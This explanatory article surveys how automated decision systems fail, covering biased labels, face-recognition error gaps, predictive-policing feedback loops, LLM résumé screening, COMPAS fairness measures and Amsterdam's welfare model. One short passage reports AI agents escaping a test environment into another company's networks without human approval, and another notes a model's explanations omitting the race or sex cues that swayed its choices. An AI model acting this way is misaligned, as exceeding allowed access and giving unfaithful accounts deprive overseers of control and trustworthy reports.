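# How automated decision systems fail in use: bias, over-reliance, brittle specification and the "rogue AI" explanation

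## What automated decision systems are and where they can fail

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a case, or gives a score or recommendation to a person who decides. Banks use these systems to approve loans, employers to sort job applications, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and welfare agencies to choose which claims to check. They range from spreadsheet formulas to recent AI programs that work through long tasks by themselves, with access to email, files and the web.

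Organisations that use these systems repeatedly run into the same problems. One is biased output, meaning errors or burdens that fall systematically more on one group than on another. Another is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A third is brittle specification. A specification is everything that sets what a system should do, including its rules, objective, thresholds, instructions and permissions. It is brittle when it works in the cases its designers foresaw but gives wrong results either in other cases or when software searches hard for ways to score well under it.

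### How wide the definition should be

Governments differ on which tools count as automated decision systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments, covers "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Because the definition includes technology that only assists, a tool is in scope under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* if it gives an officer a score, a recommendation or just a summary of the client's file, even though the officer makes the final decision. A program that rejects applicants under 18 because the regulations clearly require it is out of scope, because it doesn't replace anyone's judgment.

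Britain's data-protection regulation, the UK GDPR, has narrower rules on automated decision-making (ADM). According to draft guidance from the privacy regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), they apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and only where no human is meaningfully involved. For human involvement to count as meaningful, the reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system's limits, and has to look at every case before the decision takes effect, so spot checks do not count. A tool that screens benefit claims could therefore fall under the Canadian directive but outside the British rules if a caseworker properly reviews each claim.

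The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a paper for American state legislators, warns that the wording of one New Jersey bill is probably broad enough to cover a good deal of ordinary statistical processing. Winters (2022), in *What's in a Name?*, argued for a broad definition on behalf of the privacy group EPIC, because a less complex system can be just as harmful or inaccurate. The trade-off may be hard for a legislator, but it is easier for anyone studying failures, because over-reliance involves a person relying on a system, and a definition limited to full automation would leave out most of the settings where that happens.

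### Rules, models and agents

In a system of fixed rules, a person writes the rules and the software applies them. The ICO gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards it takes; the till then accepts or rejects each card. Anyone who can read the rule can predict the result. If the rule is wrong for some type of case, the software will decide every case of that type wrongly.

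A trained model works differently because nobody writes its rules. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank loan. The bank has records of its customers' past transactions and knows who repaid. A learning algorithm searches those records for patterns associated with repayment and produces a second algorithm, the model, which uses a new applicant's transactions to estimate the probability that they will repay. A separate step outside the model turns that probability into a yes or a no. Even the bank's own auditors may be unable to read the rules inside the model. The same method can be used for hiring, insurance or welfare fraud by changing the data and the objective.

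An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task through a series of its own actions. A rule or a scoring model returns an output for a case and stops, while an agent uses the result of each step to choose the next. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), an agent could do anything a person could do on a computer. Permissions therefore matter much more for an agent than for a scoring model. A wrong score has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent with access to a mailbox can delete the mail directly.

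Real systems often combine the three. A welfare agency might use fixed rules to check eligibility, a model to rank claims by risk, and an agent to gather documents and write to the claimant.

### One decision, stage by stage

Suppose that such an agency wants to find benefit claims that it has overpaid. Its managers begin by setting the goal, but "find overpayments" doesn't specify whether to include overpayments caused by the agency's own clerks, or one of only three pounds. Experienced investigators would settle such points case by case. Caetano and colleagues observe that managers are often not used to stating objectives as precisely as software needs, and that the software will not fill the gaps with common sense. Brittle specification can therefore begin before anyone writes code.

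The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The agency has a list of only the overpayments its investigators found, so the label is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. Most fields face the same difficulty. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) gives the examples of re-arrest as a proxy for criminal activity and medical cost as a proxy for health. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) treats the ideal target as unobservable and warns that a verdict on a model can depend heavily on which proxy the evaluators pick. If past investigators looked harder at some neighbourhoods than at others, the label will show more overpayment in those neighbourhoods, and this is a main source of biased output.

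Developers then train the model by choosing which cases and which facts about each case to use, and fitting the model to them. Different faults in the data can cause similar errors but need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag (2019) illustrate this in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* with two invented engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces, and she improves it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a hiring model that rates few women as suitable. Collecting more records doesn't help him because the labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings are skewed in the same way.

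Testing may not expose a fault of this kind. Developers hold back some cases to check the finished model, but those cases usually carry labels from the same process. The resulting accuracy figure then reflects how well the model predicts the label, as *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) points out, and not necessarily how well it predicts the true outcome. The test cases may also differ from the people the system will meet. Suresh and Guttag separate the development population from the use population because data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. A model that fits the development population but misjudges the use population is another case of brittle specification.

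Once in use, the model gives each claim a score, say 0.07 or 0.62. The score is an estimate based on similar past claims and doesn't show whether anyone has investigated this one. Someone then sets a threshold, and the system flags every claim above it. The threshold determines how many honest claimants the agency is prepared to trouble for each overpayment it finds, so it is more than a technical setting. A single threshold can also bias the output, since it may produce more wrong flags in one group than in another.

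Flagged claims go to a caseworker for review, and the caseworker may rely too heavily on the flag. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), a guide from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes an experiment in which a robot was supposed to lead 42 people out of a building in a staged fire emergency. The robot went past obvious exits and got lost, but 37 people kept following it. A caseworker with a queue of files is in a different position from someone in a fire drill, so judging how well reviewers do in practice requires evidence from real offices and clinics.

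The agency then sends a letter, opens an investigation or stops the payment. An agent scores and acts in one loop, so there may be no pause for a reviewer unless the designers build one in.

The action also produces training data for the next model, because investigators record what they find in the flagged claims. Overpayments in unchecked claims are not recorded, so a neighbourhood that drew more checks this year will show more detected overpayments next year, even if its residents are no different from anyone else. The decision itself can also change the outcome, as a loan refusal or a spell in custody does. When it does, according to *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, a model trained on the results of past decisions cannot reliably estimate the effects of a new policy.

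### Counting the errors

Suppose the agency's tool screens 10,000 claims, of which 200 are overpaid. It catches 80% of the overpaid claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Overpaid | Correctly paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the condition is present, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of cases with the condition that the system misses, here 40 of 200, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the condition that the system wrongly flags, here 490 of 9,800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the condition, here 160 of 650, or about 25%, so roughly three in four of the flags a caseworker sees are wrong.

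Many people find this surprising in a tool that catches 80% and errs on only 5%. The reason is that correct claims outnumber overpaid ones by 49 to 1, so a small slice of the large group is bigger than a large slice of the small one. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of overpaid claims caught and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = (*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*) = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049) ≈ 0.25

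If 10% of claims were overpaid, a tool with the same two error rates would make 800 correct flags and 450 wrong ones, a precision of 64%. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's error rates without knowing the base rate. Overall accuracy is a worse guide. In the original example, the tool classifies 9,470 claims correctly, or 94.7%, but a tool that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of the time.

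Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a stricter cut-off lowers the share of overpaid claims caught to 60% and the false positive rate to 1%, the agency gets 120 correct flags and 98 wrong ones. Precision rises to 55%, but the agency misses 80 overpaid claims instead of 40. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a flag leads to, because a wrong flag does more harm when it stops someone's rent money than when it prompts a phone call.

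### When the failures combine

The totals in the table can hide a biased output. Suppose the claimants belong to two groups of 5,000, each with 100 overpaid claims, and the tool wrongly flags 2% of the correct claims in the first group and 8% in the second. The first group gets 98 wrong flags and the second gets 392, but the total is still 490 and the overall rate is still 5%.

Suppose the tool treats big swings in monthly income as a sign of overpayment, which works for salaried people but not for seasonal workers. The designers did not consider seasonal workers, most of whom are in the second group. Caseworkers could clear these claims by reading the pay records, but they have come to trust the tool and confirm every flag, so 490 people receive a demand for money they do not owe. A brittle specification produced wrong flags, which fell mainly on one group, and over-reliance turned them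 into decisions. An inquiry could accurately emphasize any of these three failures.

Real incidents can also fit more than one category. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, discuss a driverless shuttle bus in Las Vegas that stopped for a reversing delivery truck and stayed there while the truck scraped it. A human driver would have sounded the horn, but the shuttle did not. The attendant could not step in quickly because company policy kept the manual controller locked in a storage compartment. The truck driver had seen the shuttle coming but looked away, and later told investigators, "I figured the thing was in control." Chanda and Banerjee classify the case under missing scenarios, one of their 28 factors. They sort these factors by whether the fault lies in a system's input, processing or output, and by whether someone did the wrong thing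 or failed to do the right thing. They concede that these categories are not clear-cut. The truck driver's misplaced trust would fit just as well under what MITRE calls overtrust.

### Two ways to describe a failure

Public debate about AI agents has introduced a competing explanation, "rogue AI", which describes a failure as the system acting on its own aims against its makers or users. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) uses the phrase "gone rogue" for an incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge or approval.

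The design-failure framing describes a failure as the result of choices about goals, data, permissions and oversight. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* describes flaws "embedded by human design". Poltorak's *Understanding What Causes Autonomous AI Systems to Misbehave* reports that the engineer Lili Su attributes recent agent incidents to gaps in training and to human configuration errors.

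## How biased outputs arise

Researchers have traced several biased outputs to particular choices about labels and data. In the best-documented case, the software did not use race, and nobody appears to have intended the result.

### A label that measures the wrong thing

That case comes from American hospitals, many of which run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product of this kind. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders rarely get to see an algorithm's inputs, its scores and what later happened to the patients,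 but the team had all three for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital.

The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

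The gap came from the label the developers trained the algorithm to predict, which was the next year's medical spending. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as difficulties with transport and childcare, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system, and how doctors perceive and treat Black patients.

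Suppose, using invented numbers, that each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending on a White patient and $1,600 on a Black patient. A White patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five each cost $8,000, so a perfect predictor of cost gives them the same score. A Black patient with four illnesses costs $6,400 and ranks below the White patient who is equally ill. Better accuracy would not help, because the prediction of cost is already right. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* makes the general point that an algorithm can satisfy group fairness criteria, which may conflict with one another, and still predict the wrong quantity.

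To estimate how much the gap mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They took the White patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation also used patients' actual illnesses in the year the algorithm was meant to predict, information that no working model would have. A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve by changing only the label. The team trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest, examining the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

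| What the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible, and the models trained on them perform about equally well overall, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles between the first label and the last. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

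The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Auditors now look for this fault. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, published in 2022, includes a check on whether the prediction target is a suitable proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. But developers still predict cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a 2024 study of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, tested its cost model for bias by comparing predicted with observed costs by race, a test the 2019 algorithm would have passed.

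Counting illnesses is also imperfect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that people with poor access to care often go undiagnosed, so a label built from recorded diagnoses can still understate how ill they are. Bias is a concern with newer hospital tools too. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) lists evaluations that found race-based reasoning in language models' answers to medical questions and racial bias in the radiology reports they wrote.

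### Groups missing from the data

Even with a good label, a model can work poorly for people who barely appear in the training data. Training generally minimises total errors. Suppose a developer has 9,500 photographs of one group and 500 of another. A change that fixes 95 errors in the first group and adds 50 in the second lowers the total by 45, so training favours it, even though the first group's error rate falls by only one percentage point while the second's rises by ten.

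Face recognition is the standard example. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and police use it to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of known people. If the model was trained on too few examples of one group to tell its members apart well, different people in that group get high similarity scores, and the search returns the wrong people. In 2019 the American standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms. According to the trade publication ID Tech, NIST found that some were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

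Gaps of this kind persist in software that police use. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec algorithm behind Britain's Police National Database. Police run about 25,000 face searches a month against the database's some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in its test database, so any match was false. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

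A false match can harm the stranger whose custody photograph is returned, but not the person in the submitted photograph. A database with more faces from one group is more likely to contain a lookalike from that group, but the laboratory ruled out this effect by using about 30,000 images of each sex from each ethnic group. It did not set out to explain the gaps it measured, so under-representation in the training data is a likely but unproven cause. The gaps are not inevitable, because an earlier test of another company's algorithm found no demographic variation in searches of this type, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the intended replacement, made by Idemia, reports that the replacement also has settings with no significant variation.

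Bias also depends on the match threshold. At 0.9 the Cognitec algorithm made no false matches, but it found the right person in only 91.9% of searches, compared with nearly 100% when the laboratory applied no threshold. It found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects, so the stricter setting removed the gap in false matches but exposed a gap in correct ones. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully opposed a more accurate version, complaining that it gave them fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier. The Home Office replies that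 trained staff check every match by eye and that it has asked for an independent inspection.

False face recognition matches have led to arrests in the United States. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead in November 2026 and ruled that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". His complaint says that the department's own policy treated a match as only a lead. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

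Most of the people affected by false matches and arrests have not been white, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Exceptions include a white grandmother named Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025, while she was babysitting, over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that she spent nearly six months in jail, lost her home, and is now suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. A dozen or so known cases fit the pattern in the laboratory tests, but we cannot calculate an error rate for any group from them because nobody has published how many searches produced them. Each case also required an officer to act on the match.

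### Outcomes recorded only for people selected

Some data leave people out because of earlier decisions. An employer learns how well someone does the job only if it hires them, and a court learns whether a prisoner reoffends only after release. The missing records belong to the people whom the old system judged least promising, so they matter more than random gaps would.

Suppose a firm has hired 40 graduates of one college and five of another. Thirty of the 40 (75%) did well, as did three of the five (60%). One more success among the five would have raised their rate to 80% and put the second college ahead. A model trained on these records gives the second college's graduates lower scores, so the firm hires fewer of them and gets less new evidence about them. If the model had overrated the second college, the firm would have hired more of its graduates and soon noticed the mistake. Estimates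 that are too low can therefore last for years, while those that are too high tend to get corrected. Groups the firm has rarely hired are more likely to be underrated in this way, because estimates based on a few people are often far off.

### Feedback from decisions into later data

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then produce more crime records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this loop in a deliberately simple model. One officer covers two areas and visits one each day, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes on record there. If the officer finds a crime, that area's record grows by one. The other area's record stays the same.

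Let the two areas have exactly the same amount of crime and begin with one recorded crime each. To keep the numbers small, assume that the officer finds a crime on every visit, since a lower rate only slows things down. One possible run begins like this:

| Day | Crimes on record, A and B | Chance that the officer goes to A | Where the officer goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 67% | A |
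| 3 | 3 and 1 | 75% | A |
| 4 | 4 and 1 | 80% | |

Area A now appears to have four times as much crime as B, only because the officer happened to go there. Half of all runs reach a four-to-one split by the fourth morning, because the chance of three visits in a row to A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four, and B has the same chance. If the officer tossed a fair coin each day, only a quarter of runs would.

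The imbalance does not even out over time. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and whose shape here depends only on the two areas' starting crime counts. When each area starts with one crime, the distribution is flat, so every split is equally likely, and in half of all runs one area ends up with at least three quarters of the patrols. Larger starting counts make the outcome less random but preserve any skew in them. If A starts with 60 recorded crimes and B with 40, A's long-run share will be between about 55% and 65% in roughly two runs out of three, even though the correct share is 50%. Such a skew can easily arise because police have tended to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods.

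A small real difference in crime has a more dramatic effect. Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. A sensible split would give B about 52% of the patrols. With *n* for the number of crimes on record in an area and *λ* for the chance of finding one on a visit, the chance that the next new record comes from B is:

*n*<sub>B</sub>*λ*<sub>B</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>*λ*<sub>B</sub>)

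If B has 50 of the 100 existing records, its expected share of new records is 52.4%. If it has 60, the expected share is 62.3%, and if it has 90, 90.8%. Because B's expected share of new records is always larger than its share of old ones, its overall share keeps growing, and in the long run the model sends every patrol to B.

Ensign and colleagues then ran the model with data from Oakland, California. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, using estimates of drug use as the true rates. Those rates would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first area, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents helps, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Giving these reports half the weight reduced the error but did not remove it.

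Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols find, in proportion to how often they visit each area. Suppose police spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, and record 90 crimes in A and ten in B. Discarding 90% of the crimes from A and 10% of those from B leaves nine from each, which is correct if the areas have equal crime. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial program, this brought the predictions back to around the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. The researchers assume that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere, but they acknowledge considerable evidence against this and say that the repair may fail if the assumption is wrong. Because their results come from simulation, they show what such a rule can do but don't measure how far any police force's records have drifted.

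### Language models that screen résumés

The causes of bias are harder to separate in a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model learns from an enormous range of text, developers train it further to behave in ways they approve of, and an employer then adds written instructions. Researchers therefore mostly test the model's outputs. They use a method from studies of human employers, in which they submit the same résumé under different names and compare the responses.

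In early tests, telling the model not to discriminate seemed to remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated such tests on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, and again found little bias. They then made the task more like real hiring by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the same warnings against discrimination, gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12%. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

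Small changes to the instructions greatly affected the bias. When the instructions included text from Meta's careers page and required a yes or no answer, three leading models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9%. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason in writing first, but returned when the instructions said the employer wanted only the top 10%. Removing names from the résumés would not be enough, because models also favoured candidates who listed an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those who listed one at Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which one model's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of its written explanations mentioned race or sex. They kept the gap below 2.5% by altering the model's internal calculations to cancel the signals associated with race and sex.

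Other studies give a different picture of how large the bias is and whom it favours. Karvonen and Marks cite An and colleagues (2025), who included job descriptions and found gaps of only 1 to 2%. They also cite a paper by Bai and colleagues (2025) which, according to its title, found that "explicitly unbiased" language models still form biased associations. The results differ partly because researchers measure different things. A test of associations measures which words a model links with a group, while a résumé test measures which candidates it would pick for interview. A model could link women with home and family yet still pick them for interview more often than men.

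The set-up of a test also affects its results. In medicine, *Same Facts, Different Updates* finds that language models given the same facts responded differently in a continuing conversation than in a fresh one. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out job descriptions, which real employers would include, and that may have made their gaps larger than An's. They also put a warning against discrimination into every prompt. It is only a guess, but a model might overcorrect in response to such a warning, and a study without one could then find a smaller gap or one in the opposite direction. Karvonen and Marks did test whether the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gap, but the gap stayed about the same when they deleted it.

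## How bias is measured and why repairs can fail

The résumé studies disagreed partly because researchers measured different things. The same problem arises in disputes over systems that flag people as risks, even when both sides use the same records. These disputes are usually about three measures of fairness.

Equal precision means that a flag is right equally often in each group. If 60% of the men a system flags have the condition, then 60% of the women it flags should have it too. Equal false positive rates mean that people without the condition are equally likely to be wrongly flagged in each group. Equal false negative rates mean that the system misses the same share of people with the condition in each group. A judge reviewing a flagged file has most reason to care about precision, while a defendant who would not reoffend has most reason to care about the false positive rate.

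### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer its questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and the program returns a score from 1 to 10. The county mainly uses the score to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request and looked up which defendants police had arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as a flag and gives these results:

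| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not later arrested, it had flagged Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Among those who were, it had given low scores to almost half of the white defendants, a larger share than of the Black defendants.

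The vendor, Northpointe (now Equivant), relied on precision, which was roughly equal across groups. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that the journalists' statistics "did not take into account the different base rates" of reoffending.

Both sides' calculations were correct. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found large gaps in the error rates even at a much higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics had called too low. Differences in criminal history don't explain the whole gap either. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

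ProPublica made a mistake in assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that the error raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the finding that started the dispute still holds.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides could not both have been satisfied. Her proof needs only the definitions. Write *p* for a group's base rate, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for precision. The people whom the tool flags correctly make up a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and those whom it flags wrongly make up a share (1 − *p*) × FPR. Precision fixes the ratio between them. At a precision of 0.6, for example, there are four wrong flags for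 every six right ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each right one. Therefore:

(1 − *p*) × FPR = *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people will reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. Because four in ten flags are wrong, it also flags about 233 of the 500 who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 47%. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The tool flags 210 of the 300 who will reoffend and 140 of the 700 who will not, a false positive rate of 20%. People who will not reoffend are more likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate, because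 that group has more wrong flags and fewer people who will not reoffend.

The result means that no tool can be equal on all three measures when base rates differ, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. More data or a better algorithm will not change that. A developer can still equalise any two of the measures, and the identity doesn't determine which two.

Chouldechova considers three options. The first is to keep precision and false positive rates equal, which can mean missing many reoffenders. To bring the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County down to the white rate at the same precision, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. The second is to keep precision and false negative rates equal, which produces the false positive rates of 47% and 20% in the example above. The third is to let precision differ, which she thinks may be best in some cases.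 A developer can do this by setting a separate threshold for each group. In the example, cutting the first group's false positive rate to 20% would leave 350 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, a precision of 78% against 60% in the other group. A flag would then be stronger evidence against people in the first group than in the second, and two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their group. Exact equality may not be worth requiring, though, because Chouldechova finds that letting precision differ by even a few percentage points allows a wide range of error rates.

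Choosing among these options means deciding who should bear the errors, and that depends on what a flag does. If each flag added 12 months in custody, then at the COMPAS false positive rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants. When a flag brings help, such as a place in a care programme, the people the system misses lose out, so the false negative rate matters more.

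### When the recorded base rate is wrong

All these calculations treat a new arrest as a new offence. This is the label problem described earlier, and it affects tests of fairness as well as the models. Chouldechova raises it herself, citing FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, policing may account for some or all of the difference between the groups' recorded base rates.

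An invented case shows how far this can mislead. Half the members of each of two groups reoffend, and a tool flags 70% of the reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both, so it is equal on all three measures. Police arrest 90% of reoffenders in the heavily policed group and 60% in the lightly policed one, whether or not the tool flagged them. An auditor who works from arrest records will calculate the following:

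| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45% | 30% |
| Precision | 70% | 47% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 34% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |

The tool appears biased against the lightly policed group. A developer who raised that group's threshold to correct this apparent bias would create a real bias against the other group.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats the conflict between the measures as a fact about the people concerned. If the true base rates are equal, the identity allows all three measures to be equal. The reply is less useful to someone building a tool, because nobody knows the true rates.

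### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A national scandal led Amsterdam's welfare department to make one of the most careful known attempts to build a fair risk model. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families went into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

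Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and results for real applicants. The main story from their joint investigation is *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), and the technical account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports).

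In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's screening, send fewer people to the investigators and be right about a larger share of them.

The city took most of the precautions that experts recommend. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets and previous benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients,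 objected. It persuaded the city to drop some of the variables, and in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Officials also had to choose a measure of fairness. They settled on the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is not the false positive rate, which leaves out of the count anyone who deserved a flag. Lighthouse Reports gives results for the original model that show how much depends on the choice:

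| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every line except the last, which shows that flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that, according to the labels, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation. With base rates that far apart, Chouldechova's identity guarantees a conflict between fairness measures.

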